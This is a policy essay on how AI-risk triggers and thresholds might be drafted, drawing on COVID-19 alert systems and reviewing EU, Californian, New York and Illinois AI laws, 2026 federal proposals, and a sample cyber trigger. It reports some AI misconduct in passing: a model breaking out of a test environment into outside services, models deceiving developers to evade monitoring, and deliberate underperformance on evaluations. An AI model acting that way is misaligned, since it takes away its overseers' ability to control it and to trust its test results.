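The CDC had to replace a measure during the COVID-19 pandemic. From 2021 it rated transmission in each US county partly by new cases, and 100 or more per 100,000 people in a week counted as high. By early 2022 the Omicron variant had put more than nine in ten counties in that category, so the rating hardly distinguished between them. Vaccines and earlier infections had also made the average case less dangerous, and more people were testing at home without reporting the result.

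Immunity and under-reporting shift the right case threshold in opposite directions. Suppose 1% of reported cases end in death, so 100 reported cases correspond to one death. If immunity cuts that share to 0.2%, one death corresponds to 500 reported cases. If half of all cases then go unreported, it corresponds to only 250. An agency that corrected for immunity alone would set the threshold twice as high as it should be.

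In February 2022 the CDC introduced "community levels", which combined cases with hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. A county with fewer than 200 weekly cases per 100,000 people reached the high level at 20 admissions per 100,000 or 15% of beds. At 200 or more cases, the thresholds fell to 10 admissions or 10% of beds. More than 70% of Americans were immediately at a low or medium level, where the CDC no longer recommended masks for everyone indoors. Because the danger had not changed overnight, critics could reasonably ask whether the agency had improved its measure or only relaxed its advice.

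In May 2023 the CDC dropped cases and bed occupancy from its COVID-19 alert levels and kept only hospital admissions, with thresholds of 10 and 20 per 100,000. *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie et al., 2023) found that the new levels matched the old ones about 99% of the time. This made the change easy to adopt, but it doesn't show that either set of levels predicted deaths.

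In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) found that measures such as the community levels had not reliably predicted severe outcomes, and that agencies often didn't say how they weighed false alarms against misses. They proposed regularly recalculating the threshold from the recent relationship between hospital admissions and deaths three weeks later. This predicted deaths better than fixed thresholds did, and adding cases and bed use to admissions brought no consistent improvement. They thought the main difficulty was that the relationship between the indicators and deaths kept changing.

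AI benchmarks have the same problem when leaked questions or better tools change what a score means. But the CDC could check its levels against thousands of deaths within weeks. AI testers rarely observe the harm they are trying to predict, so they can't recalculate a threshold this way. They can at least run the old and new measures side by side before switching and publish which models would change category.

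### Britain's five levels and the question of who decides

In May 2020 the British government announced five COVID-19 alert levels. Level 3 meant the virus was in general circulation, level 4 meant transmission was also high or rising exponentially, and level 5 meant the virus could soon overwhelm health services. The chief medical officers of the four UK nations set the level, with advice from the new Joint Biosecurity Centre. The prime minister said the level would depend mainly on the rate of transmission and the number of cases, but the government published no numerical thresholds for changing it.

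Ministers kept control of the restrictions. The government's plan associated level 4 with the existing lockdown and level 3 with gradually relaxing it. But on 1 June, while the country was still at level 4, England reopened some school classes and let groups of six meet outdoors. The medical officers lowered the level to 3 on 19 June. They raised it again on 21 September, but England's next national lockdown didn't begin until 5 November, 45 days later.

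Because the alert level and the response were decided separately, ministers who wanted to reopen schools didn't need the medical officers to understate the danger. Karnofsky described pressure of this kind at Anthropic, where declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant a long pause. But the separation also meant that the public couldn't tell what a change of level would lead to. Similarly, if outside assessors decide whether an AI model has met a trigger but the company can choose any response, their finding may have little effect. The rule should therefore set a minimum response and let the company do more.

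### Alarms that stay on

An expiry date does not end an alarm if the people in charge can always find a reason to renew it. WHO's recommendations during an emergency lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and the regulations say they may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. Yet WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and has kept renewing it for more than twelve years. Polio still crosses borders, and ending the emergency could weaken the effort to eradicate it. But after about 50 three-month periods, governments can learn little from a renewal about whether the danger is growing.

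Individual Ebola outbreaks have a much clearer ending. Kenya and Nigeria both had cases in 2026, and by November both were counting the 42 days without a new case that mark the end of an outbreak. The rule works because the longest usual time between infection and symptoms is known. The 42-day period is twice that long, so an undetected chain of infection would probably have been noticed by then.

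AI has no such period, because a dangerous ability can go unused for years. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, an AI alarm can easily become permanent, as OpenAI's High rating for biology almost has. A drafter can still state in advance which evidence would end the alarm, such as a controlled trial in which the model gives novices little help, or an outside review that finds the safeguards work.

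Whether a response should expire by default depends on what it is. A pause could lapse after 90 days unless an outside assessor renews it and publishes new reasons, because each extra day does more harm if the alarm was false. Filters on dangerous answers should stay until someone shows they are unnecessary. If an alarm has been renewed several times on the same evidence, the company should make its response a standing rule and set a higher threshold for the next alarm.

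### What an AI trigger can borrow

AI triggers can repeat the mistake of phase 6 by measuring breadth instead of severity. A composite index rises when a model improves at many things, and a count of companies with a certain ability shows how far that ability has spread. Neither measures how much damage one use could do. A drafter should assess breadth and severity separately and let either one start a review, because requiring both would miss a model that few people use but that could help one of them cause a catastrophe. A pause on the whole industry could require both.

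The investigator and the experts agreed least about seriousness, so an AI rule needs to describe it in detail. Anthropic's comparison with the harm of COVID-19 gives assessors a more specific standard than the word "severe" does. The list of diseases that countries must always report is a precedent for requiring companies to report a few unmistakable events, such as a break-in during a test, without first debating how severe they are.

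Expert judgement is still necessary, and the Bundibugyo declaration is a good model for it. One named official made the decision and publicly gave reasons under each criterion, and a committee examined the decision two days later. Under the regulations, WHO must consult the affected country, but if they can't agree within 48 hours, WHO goes ahead with the formal procedure. An AI regulator could give a company a chance to respond with a similar deadline.

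WHO doesn't sell what it assesses, which gives its Director-General an advantage over most people judging AI models. But WHO's recommendations aren't binding. It could only advise governments against closing their borders, whereas a company can stop its own work the same day, as OpenAI did with insecure work on Astra.

Outbreaks also leave evidence that many people can find independently. Ugandan hospitals detected Bundibugyo without relying on Congo's laboratories. By contrast, an unreleased AI model may exist only on its developer's computers, so if the developer's tests miss an ability, nobody else can notice it until the model is released or does harm.

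## Putting the trigger into law

An unreleased AI model may exist only on its developer's computers, so a law about such models needs to start from a fact that the developer can't easily hide or dispute. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that first use the amount of computation that went into training a model to determine whether it is covered. A second, vaguer test determines which of the covered models are dangerous, and the three states leave each company to write that test. None of the four laws uses a benchmark score as a threshold.

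### The EU's presumption and its back-up routes

*Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. Engineers measure training computation in these operations, which are single additions or multiplications of the numbers inside a model. The act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk.

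The act counts a model's capabilities as high-impact if they equal or surpass those of the leading models (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Like Magic's 50%, this number is therefore a fixed proxy for a standard that changes as the leading models improve.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

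The Commission can also designate a model that the count misses. It must consider seven criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*: the number of parameters, the training data, the training computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The act sets a figure only for reach, presuming a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Because there is no required benchmark score, the Commission can drop a saturated test without amending the act, but a provider can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

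A panel of independent scientists can prompt the Commission to act by sending it a "qualified alert". *Article 90* requires only that the panel have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the panel's members can issue an alert. This low threshold suits the response because an alert only allows the Commission to start assessing the matter.

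For models the act covers, companies set the finer thresholds themselves. The EU's code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, calls for them to define risk tiers based on capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached.

### What the state laws cover

California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A start-up with little revenue would not have to set any thresholds for an equally large model, but it would still have to report incidents.

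SB 53 does define the harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Information from the model doesn't count if people could already get it from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A rival's release of a dangerous model therefore doesn't raise the baseline, although it can under Amazon's wording.

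New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of these definitions.

| Law | Training computation | Main duties apply from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who can change the computation figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | August 2025 | Without undue delay | The Commission |
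| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | January 2026 | 15 days | The legislature, after yearly advice from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | January 2027 | 72 hours | The legislature, after yearly advice from January 2028 |
| Illinois | Above 10^26 | January 2028 | 72 hours | The legislature, after yearly advice from January 2029 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

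The incident rules are the only part of the state laws where the legislature itself wrote a trigger based on what a model does. A "critical safety incident" includes stealing or tampering with a model's weights when this leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI's July 2026 incidents are a good test of these rules. On the public facts, the break-ins at Hugging Face and four other services were none of these, because nobody was hurt and no damage near $1 billion came to light.

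The fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks out of a test environment gets around controls, but it may not deceive anyone. The definition also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out, so OpenAI could have argued either that the definition covered its incident or that it didn't. A rule requiring companies to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system would have removed that doubt. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, likewise concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

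### Why legislators count computation

A company can estimate its training computation before training starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations. Its developer knows months ahead that the model will be above the EU threshold and below the American one. The developer can't run a capability test that early, because the model doesn't exist yet.

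Computation is also, in Rijo's words, "easy to count and hard to fake". A company's own records show how many chips it used and for how long, and neither elicitation nor leaked questions affect the total. A judge can check this total much more easily than a claim that a model gives "meaningful uplift".

Legislators knew that they were using computation as a substitute for capability. Recital 111, part of the EU act's explanatory preamble, calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold that should change over time. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day also pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

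### How the figures go stale

In late 2024, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* described models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies". By June 2025, 12 developers had published 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, according to an Epoch AI count that Rijo cites. The first was GPT-4, in March 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months.

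Far fewer models exceed the states' threshold of 10^26, but developers are on course to pass it too. If training runs triple in size every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, they grow tenfold in about 25 months. Developers that were at 10^25 in June 2025 would reach 10^26 in July 2027, half a year after New York's law takes effect.

An outdated threshold can be too low or too high, depending on its purpose. Suppose, again following Anthropic's example, that better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If a threshold was set at 10^25 in March 2023, then three years later it should be 27 times higher, at 2.7 × 10^26, to single out the leading models. To catch every model as capable as those of March 2023, it should instead be 27 times lower, at about 3.7 × 10^23. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 729.

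It is unclear whether the EU act's threshold is meant to catch a fixed ability or to pick out the leading models. Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust the threshold for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that it reflects the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold for the first purpose, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it for the second. The Commission has described its aim as singling out the most advanced models, which favours raising it. But a model that could help a novice make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, when it may be far from the most advanced.

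Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 operations would bring a large share of general-purpose models under it, because the Commission already treats models as general-purpose if they are trained with more than 10^23 operations and produce text, images or video. That might be tolerable for a brief notification but not for the act's full set of duties.

Capable models have already been trained with less computation than the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU figure and 3% of the American one. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. To bring R1's total to 10^25, this later stage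 would have needed twice as much computation as training V3, and it used far less.

All four laws count later stages of training. The state laws list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU recital adds the computation used to generate artificial training data. Even with these stages included, the total isn't a good measure of ability, because an operation in reinforcement learning can add much more ability than one in pretraining. The total also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers, which can change its score a lot, as it did for Grok 4 Fast.

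Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, opens a wider gap. New York's original law covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, has no such clause. If a company used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model on the answers of a rival's model that took 3 × 10^26, the amended law would apparently not cover the new model.

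The original cost limits would also have become outdated. The law covered a frontier model only if its computing cost more than $100 million, so as chips got cheaper, equally capable models would have fallen outside its scope.

These gaps grow as the American figure ages. It dates from a US executive order of October 2023, so it will be more than four years old when the main Illinois duties begin in January 2028. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 will take about a hundredth of that by then. The figure still helps identify the companies that run the largest training projects, but it can't be used to rule out danger in anyone else's models.

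### Who has to prove what, and to whom

Tests for dangerous capabilities often end without a clear answer, so the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. The EU places it on the provider if a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 lets the provider argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the argument isn't well enough supported, the Commission rejects it and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. Below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for giving a model that classification.

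Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption, and it resembles the "cannot rule out" standard in company policies. It makes a low threshold more acceptable, because a provider whose large model turned out weak can rebut the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider can base its argument on the model's capabilities. Low benchmark scores could support that argument, which gives the provider a reason to test its own model badly. The Commission should therefore hold these tests to a minimum standard of elicitation.

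The presumption doesn't cover capable models below the threshold. Someone has to notice them, and the provider has no duty to notify the Commission unless its model has high-impact capabilities by some other measure. To close part of this gap, the law could, for example, also presume systemic risk in any model that matches a named reference model on a composite index, however little computation went into it.

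A provider that the Commission designates can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, or it can go to court. Courts usually defer to regulators on complex technical questions. They check whether the regulator followed the procedure, gave reasons and avoided obvious errors, and they would rarely decide for themselves how capable a model is. An agency that published its criteria and evidence beforehand is therefore in a much stronger position than one that relies on unexplained judgement.

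In the American states, a court would have even less to say about capability. A judge could decide whether a company followed its threshold but not whether the threshold was sensible. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, had the same limits. Violations of a precise threshold are easier to prove, so these laws give companies a reason to prefer vague ones.

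Companies can also change their thresholds. All three states require a company to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. In May 2025 Anthropic loosened its security target about a week before it released Claude Opus 4. Under these rules, a company that did the same could wait until about three weeks after the release to publish its reasons. Requiring 30 days' notice would let outsiders object before the change takes effect.

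*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require a yearly independent audit. From 2028, a large developer must give an auditor access to unredacted documents, and it can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The audit should expose a company that ignored its own trigger, but an auditor could approve a company that set its threshold far too high.

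### Three federal proposals from 2026

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but three proposals from the autumn of 2026 show how much the choice of event matters.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would reach existing systems. If so, the trigger would be met on the day the law took effect and couldn't be used to identify which later models were more dangerous. Supporters who want development to stop now may accept that. But the law would respond to early signs with a ban, the most drastic response, and the cost-ratio rule supports that only if a miss would be enormously worse than a needless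 ban. Each trait would also need a precise definition, since US courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The triggering event would take place inside companies, so inspectors would need the kind of inside access that METR had at Anthropic. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the law would also have to state how much of the work AI may do.

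Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a milder response in November. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a "much stronger" model to help build the next one. Amodei also wants the law to require evaluators inside the company, who could see the model's test results and whether researchers were using it. The wait ends automatically, so a false alarm would do limited harm.

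The law would need to specify what a model must be "much stronger" than. If it compared each model only with the previous one, a company could move up in small steps and never wait, so the comparison should be with the last model that went through a waiting period. General strength would still trigger the wait, so the rule would suit worries about runaway AI research better than those about a model with one dangerous skill.

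The third proposal is a confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

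A court is the most independent judge in any of the three proposals, but proof that a catastrophe is imminent would come too late. Company triggers have mostly fired because nobody could rule out a dangerous capability, which is far weaker evidence. On 6 August OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was at OpenAI's Critical level, and even with full access to the model, it needed 25 more days to confirm that it was. A government without that access would have needed longer, and would then have had to show that someone was about to cause a catastrophe with the model. This test might suit a permanent ban on a model. For a short pause, a judge could instead ask whether the government had reasonable grounds for concern, and require stronger evidence for each extension.

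### Fixing the number in the statute or delegating it

If a statute sets the threshold as a number, companies can plan a training run that takes months, knowing which rules will apply at the end of it. The threshold is also harder to weaken quietly, because changing it requires a public vote.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision, so wanting a change isn't evidence of regulatory capture. But if an official can change the one number that decides which companies have to comply, those companies will contact that official often.

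The argument for letting an agency update the trigger is that it can act faster than a legislature. SB 53 took almost nine months from its introduction to the governor's signature. If California's first yearly recommendation, due by 1 January 2027, took as long to become law, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by more than half in the meantime, assuming algorithms improve threefold a year. The drafters of an earlier Californian bill tried to avoid this delay. The California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 1047*, describes amendments that would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 lets its agency only recommend changes. New York's regulator may adopt rules to carry out the RAISE Act, but the act doesn't expressly let it change the 10^26 figure.

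A regulator may also leave its delegated power unused. The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments on an update. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, six days before enforcement began.

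The act obliges the Commission to update the figure "when necessary", and the Commission decides when that is. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, since anyone can see when it has passed. The statute could also state what happens if the agency misses the deadline. For example, the figure could change automatically by a set formula. Companies would then know the default in advance, and an agency that wanted a different number would have to publish its reasons.

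The event itself should stay in the statute. EU law already sets a similar limit, since the Commission may use delegated acts only for a law's non-essential elements. Legislators would decide whether the law covers the most advanced models or models that reach a fixed level of danger, and the agency would only update the number to match that choice. Without that decision, an agency could raise or lower the number by a large factor and defend either change as an update.

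California is unlikely to switch from a computation trigger to a capability trigger under the instructions for its yearly review. The Department of Technology has to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. A capability test can't meet the last condition because testers need a finished model, but a computation threshold can. The department could keep the computation threshold as the early test and recommend that the law also cover models below it if they meet a capability test after training.

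## Drafting a trigger, testing it on past cases and keeping it current

If California or another government adds a capability test to its computation threshold, someone will have to write the test out in full. The table below gives an example trigger for cyber attacks. Nobody has adopted it, and a drafter should expect to change its numbers. It assumes a government testing institute with access to unreleased models, although an outside tester could fill the same role in a company policy.

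### A worked cyber trigger

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Event | With its safeguards off, the model can take over a fully patched corporate network that a professional security team is defending, without help from anyone trained in security. |
| 2. Measures | (a) The model's score on an index of many cyber benchmarks. (b) Ten attempts at each of several private simulated networks, with at least 100 million tokens per attempt. The developer repeats both on the version it plans to release. |
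| 3. Threshold | Either (a) a score at least five points above the reference model's in the same edition of the index, or (b) one complete takeover of a network that the reference model failed to take over in ten attempts. |
| 4. Reference model | The last model that went through the review. The institute keeps it available and runs it on every new measure. |
| 5. Response | The developer moves the model to isolated systems and gives outside evaluators full access for 30 days. Nobody else gets new access until they report. |
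| 6. Decision | The developer submits every completed run within three days. The head of the institute then has five working days to announce, with reasons, whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the deadline passes without a decision, the review starts. |
| 7. Ending | Evaluators clear the model if it fails in 30 serious attempts at the event. Otherwise the added safeguards stay, and limits on who may use the model lapse after 90 days unless the institute renews them for new reasons. |
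| 8. Retirement | A measure lapses after 12 months, or as soon as the three best models score within sampling error of its real ceiling. |
| 9. Replacement | Before switching, the institute runs the new measure beside the old one on at least ten models, including the reference model. It keeps a public list of versions. |
| 10. Default | While neither measure is valid, every new model above the law's computation threshold goes to review. A longer pause requires a finding by outside experts. |

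The event combines two dangers that appear in most company policies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026): a model that lets non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that runs a whole attack by itself. Clause 1 covers both, because the person using the model may be a novice or may not be involved at all. The Forum also reports that developers have to judge for themselves what "significant" help is and have reached little agreement on what good security means, so the clause describes a target instead of using either term. Like most company policies, the clause doesn't cover expert attackers whom a model only makes faster, and a drafter worried about them needs a second trigger.

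If leading models can already cause the event that a trigger describes, the trigger would go off on its first day. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the testing company Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so this event had probably not happened yet.

Epoch AI already calculates an index of the kind in clause 2. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this index adds 34 cyber benchmarks to those in the general index. Leaked answers to one benchmark would have a limited effect on the total, but the index may lag behind new releases. Epoch AI rates a model only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, a rule worth copying because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Nobody can look up the answers for the private networks, but a tester may have only two or three of them, so luck affects the results more. Either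 measure is enough to start a review, since a needless review does little harm.

With ten attempts, a model that takes over a network 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 65% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs two such networks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that attempts used up to 100 million tokens and that a larger budget would probably have improved the results further. A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI tested first and became the first model to complete both networks. Clause 2 therefore sets a minimum token budget and requires a second round of tests before release.

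On Epoch AI's scale, a five-point margin is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The reference model changes only after a review, so a developer can't avoid a review by releasing many small improvements. Reviewers still judge the model against the fixed event in clause 1, so the standard for danger doesn't rise with the reference model.

A 30-day review is realistic, because OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting to confirming that Astra was at the company's Critical level. The silence rule in clause 6 removes any benefit from delay. If a model fails all 30 attempts under clause 7, its true success rate is probably below 10%, provided it isn't deliberately underperforming.

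Limits on access lapse because they lose their value once anyone can download a similar model. AISI found that the best model with public weights in June 2026, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks and Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks, which put it four to seven months behind the leading models. The comparison is also an example of a government institute using named older models as yardsticks.

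### Retiring and replacing a measure

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) point out that companies have little reason to retire a benchmark that makes their models look good, and that no regulator requires them to. They list seven grounds for retirement, including saturation, contamination, labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter. Under their proposal, whoever retires a benchmark would publish a report explaining how to read past results, and developers could appeal. Benchmarks with repairable faults would get a new version number instead. They also suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a public list of retired tests for dangerous abilities. Akhtar and colleagues want test-makers to decide at the design stage how a benchmark will be retired once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable.

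San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately leave out exact cut-offs, but a legal trigger needs one. Clause 8 measures the distance to the real ceiling, which can be far below 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the ceiling for ExploitGym, a set of 898 software flaws, at about 65%, because many of the flaws don't allow the kind of attack the test requires. The sampling error on 898 tasks is about three points either way, so the measure would lapse if the three best models all scored above 62%, even though the raw scores would seem to leave more than a third of the test unsolved.

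AISI's experience suggests that cyber tests will rarely remain useful until the 12-month limit. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The test collection had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

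It did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI keeps so that new results stay comparable with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The score under the limit is useful for following a trend, but a trigger shouldn't depend on it, because an attacker can use more tokens. AISI is preparing harder networks, including some with active defenders.

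Running the old and new measures together matters because two tests of the same ability can give very different results. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, recalls a June 2025 estimate that the best models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes on cyber tasks. A Lyptus Research study found a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, which would have raised six minutes to only about 16 minutes over those eight months.

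Progress may have been faster than that, but the methods also differed. Peters had run each task once and relied heavily on AI to estimate how long tasks take humans, while Lyptus worked with ten security professionals. A drafter who switched from the first study to the second and kept a one-hour threshold would have seen models exceed it without knowing how much of the increase reflected real progress. The ten-model comparison in clause 9 would have shown the difference between the two methods and let the drafter reset the threshold.

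The public list should give each version's dates, estimated ceiling and reference score but not its tasks, so even a secret test can have one. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing leading models. One tester told Axios that public cyber benchmarks had been "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Keeping a replacement test secret may keep it useful for longer, but if the agencies also hide its version history, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it lacked the capability or because the test changed.

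### Two defaults for when no measure is valid

If a measure lapses before its replacement is ready, the law can either presume that every new model has the capability or have experts judge each one.

Under the presumption, the burden falls on developers and their customers, including security teams that wanted the model for defence. In the earlier example of 20 new models a year, 2 of them dangerous, the 18 safe models would go through needless reviews, for a loss of 18. Suppose that experts without a valid test would catch 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. They would order only 1.8 needless reviews a year but miss 0.6 dangerous models. If each miss counts as much as 50 needless reviews, the total loss would be about 32, and the public would bear nearly all of it.

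If the response is a pause that costs 20, the result reverses, because the presumption would cost 360 a year and expert judgement about 66. Clause 10 therefore presumes that a model has the capability when the response is a review, but requires an expert finding for anything longer.

A company that faces automatic reviews also has a reason to help build the next test, whereas one that expects lenient experts may prefer that the broken test not be replaced. But the presumption burdens developers even when the institute causes the delay, so they should be able to offer other evidence that a model is weak, as the EU allows for models above its computation threshold.

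### Three designs on the record from 2024 to 2026

No public series of cyber scores covers the whole period, so this test uses the general capabilities index. Epoch AI publishes each model's score and release date. The table shows the highest score over time, from GPT-4 to June 2026. Each rule is assumed to have taken effect on 1 January 2024.

The first rule fires at a fixed score of 135, nine points above GPT-4. The second fires when a model scores at least five points above the last reviewed model, starting from GPT-4. The third fires when a new record is at least six months ahead of trend. That lead is the gain over the previous record, converted into months of progress at the previous year's average pace, minus the months since that record.

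| Release | Model | Score | Fixed score | Margin | Break in trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | | | |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | | | |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | | | Fires |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | | | Fires |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | | | |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | Fires | Fires | |
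| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | Fires | | |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | Fires | | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Fires | Fires | |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | Fires | | |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | Fires | | |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | Fires | | |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | Fires | Fires | |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | Fires | | |
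| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | Fires | Fires | |

The table omits o3-pro, which led for 58 days in mid-2025 with a score between those of o3 and GPT-5. Including it could change some of the margin rule's dates but not its total.

Two events help show whether a rule fired in time. In August 2025, as Peters notes, Anthropic described an extortion campaign in which a low-skilled attacker had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. A rule counts as late if it first fired fewer than 60 days before an event, because the earlier example allowed 60 days for installing safeguards. A rule is informative as long as the next model to set a record could fall on either side of its threshold. The results table also includes a higher fixed score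 for comparison.

| Rule | Firings | Late or missing | Informative for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 135 | 11 | Neither event | 8 of 30 months |
| Fixed score of 155 | 3 | More than five months late for the extortion campaign | 25 of 30 months |
| Margin of five points | 5 | Neither event, though with only 61 days to spare before Mythos Preview | 30 of 30 months |
| Break in trend | 3 | No firing in the 18 months before Mythos Preview | 30 of 30 months, but silent for the last 21 |

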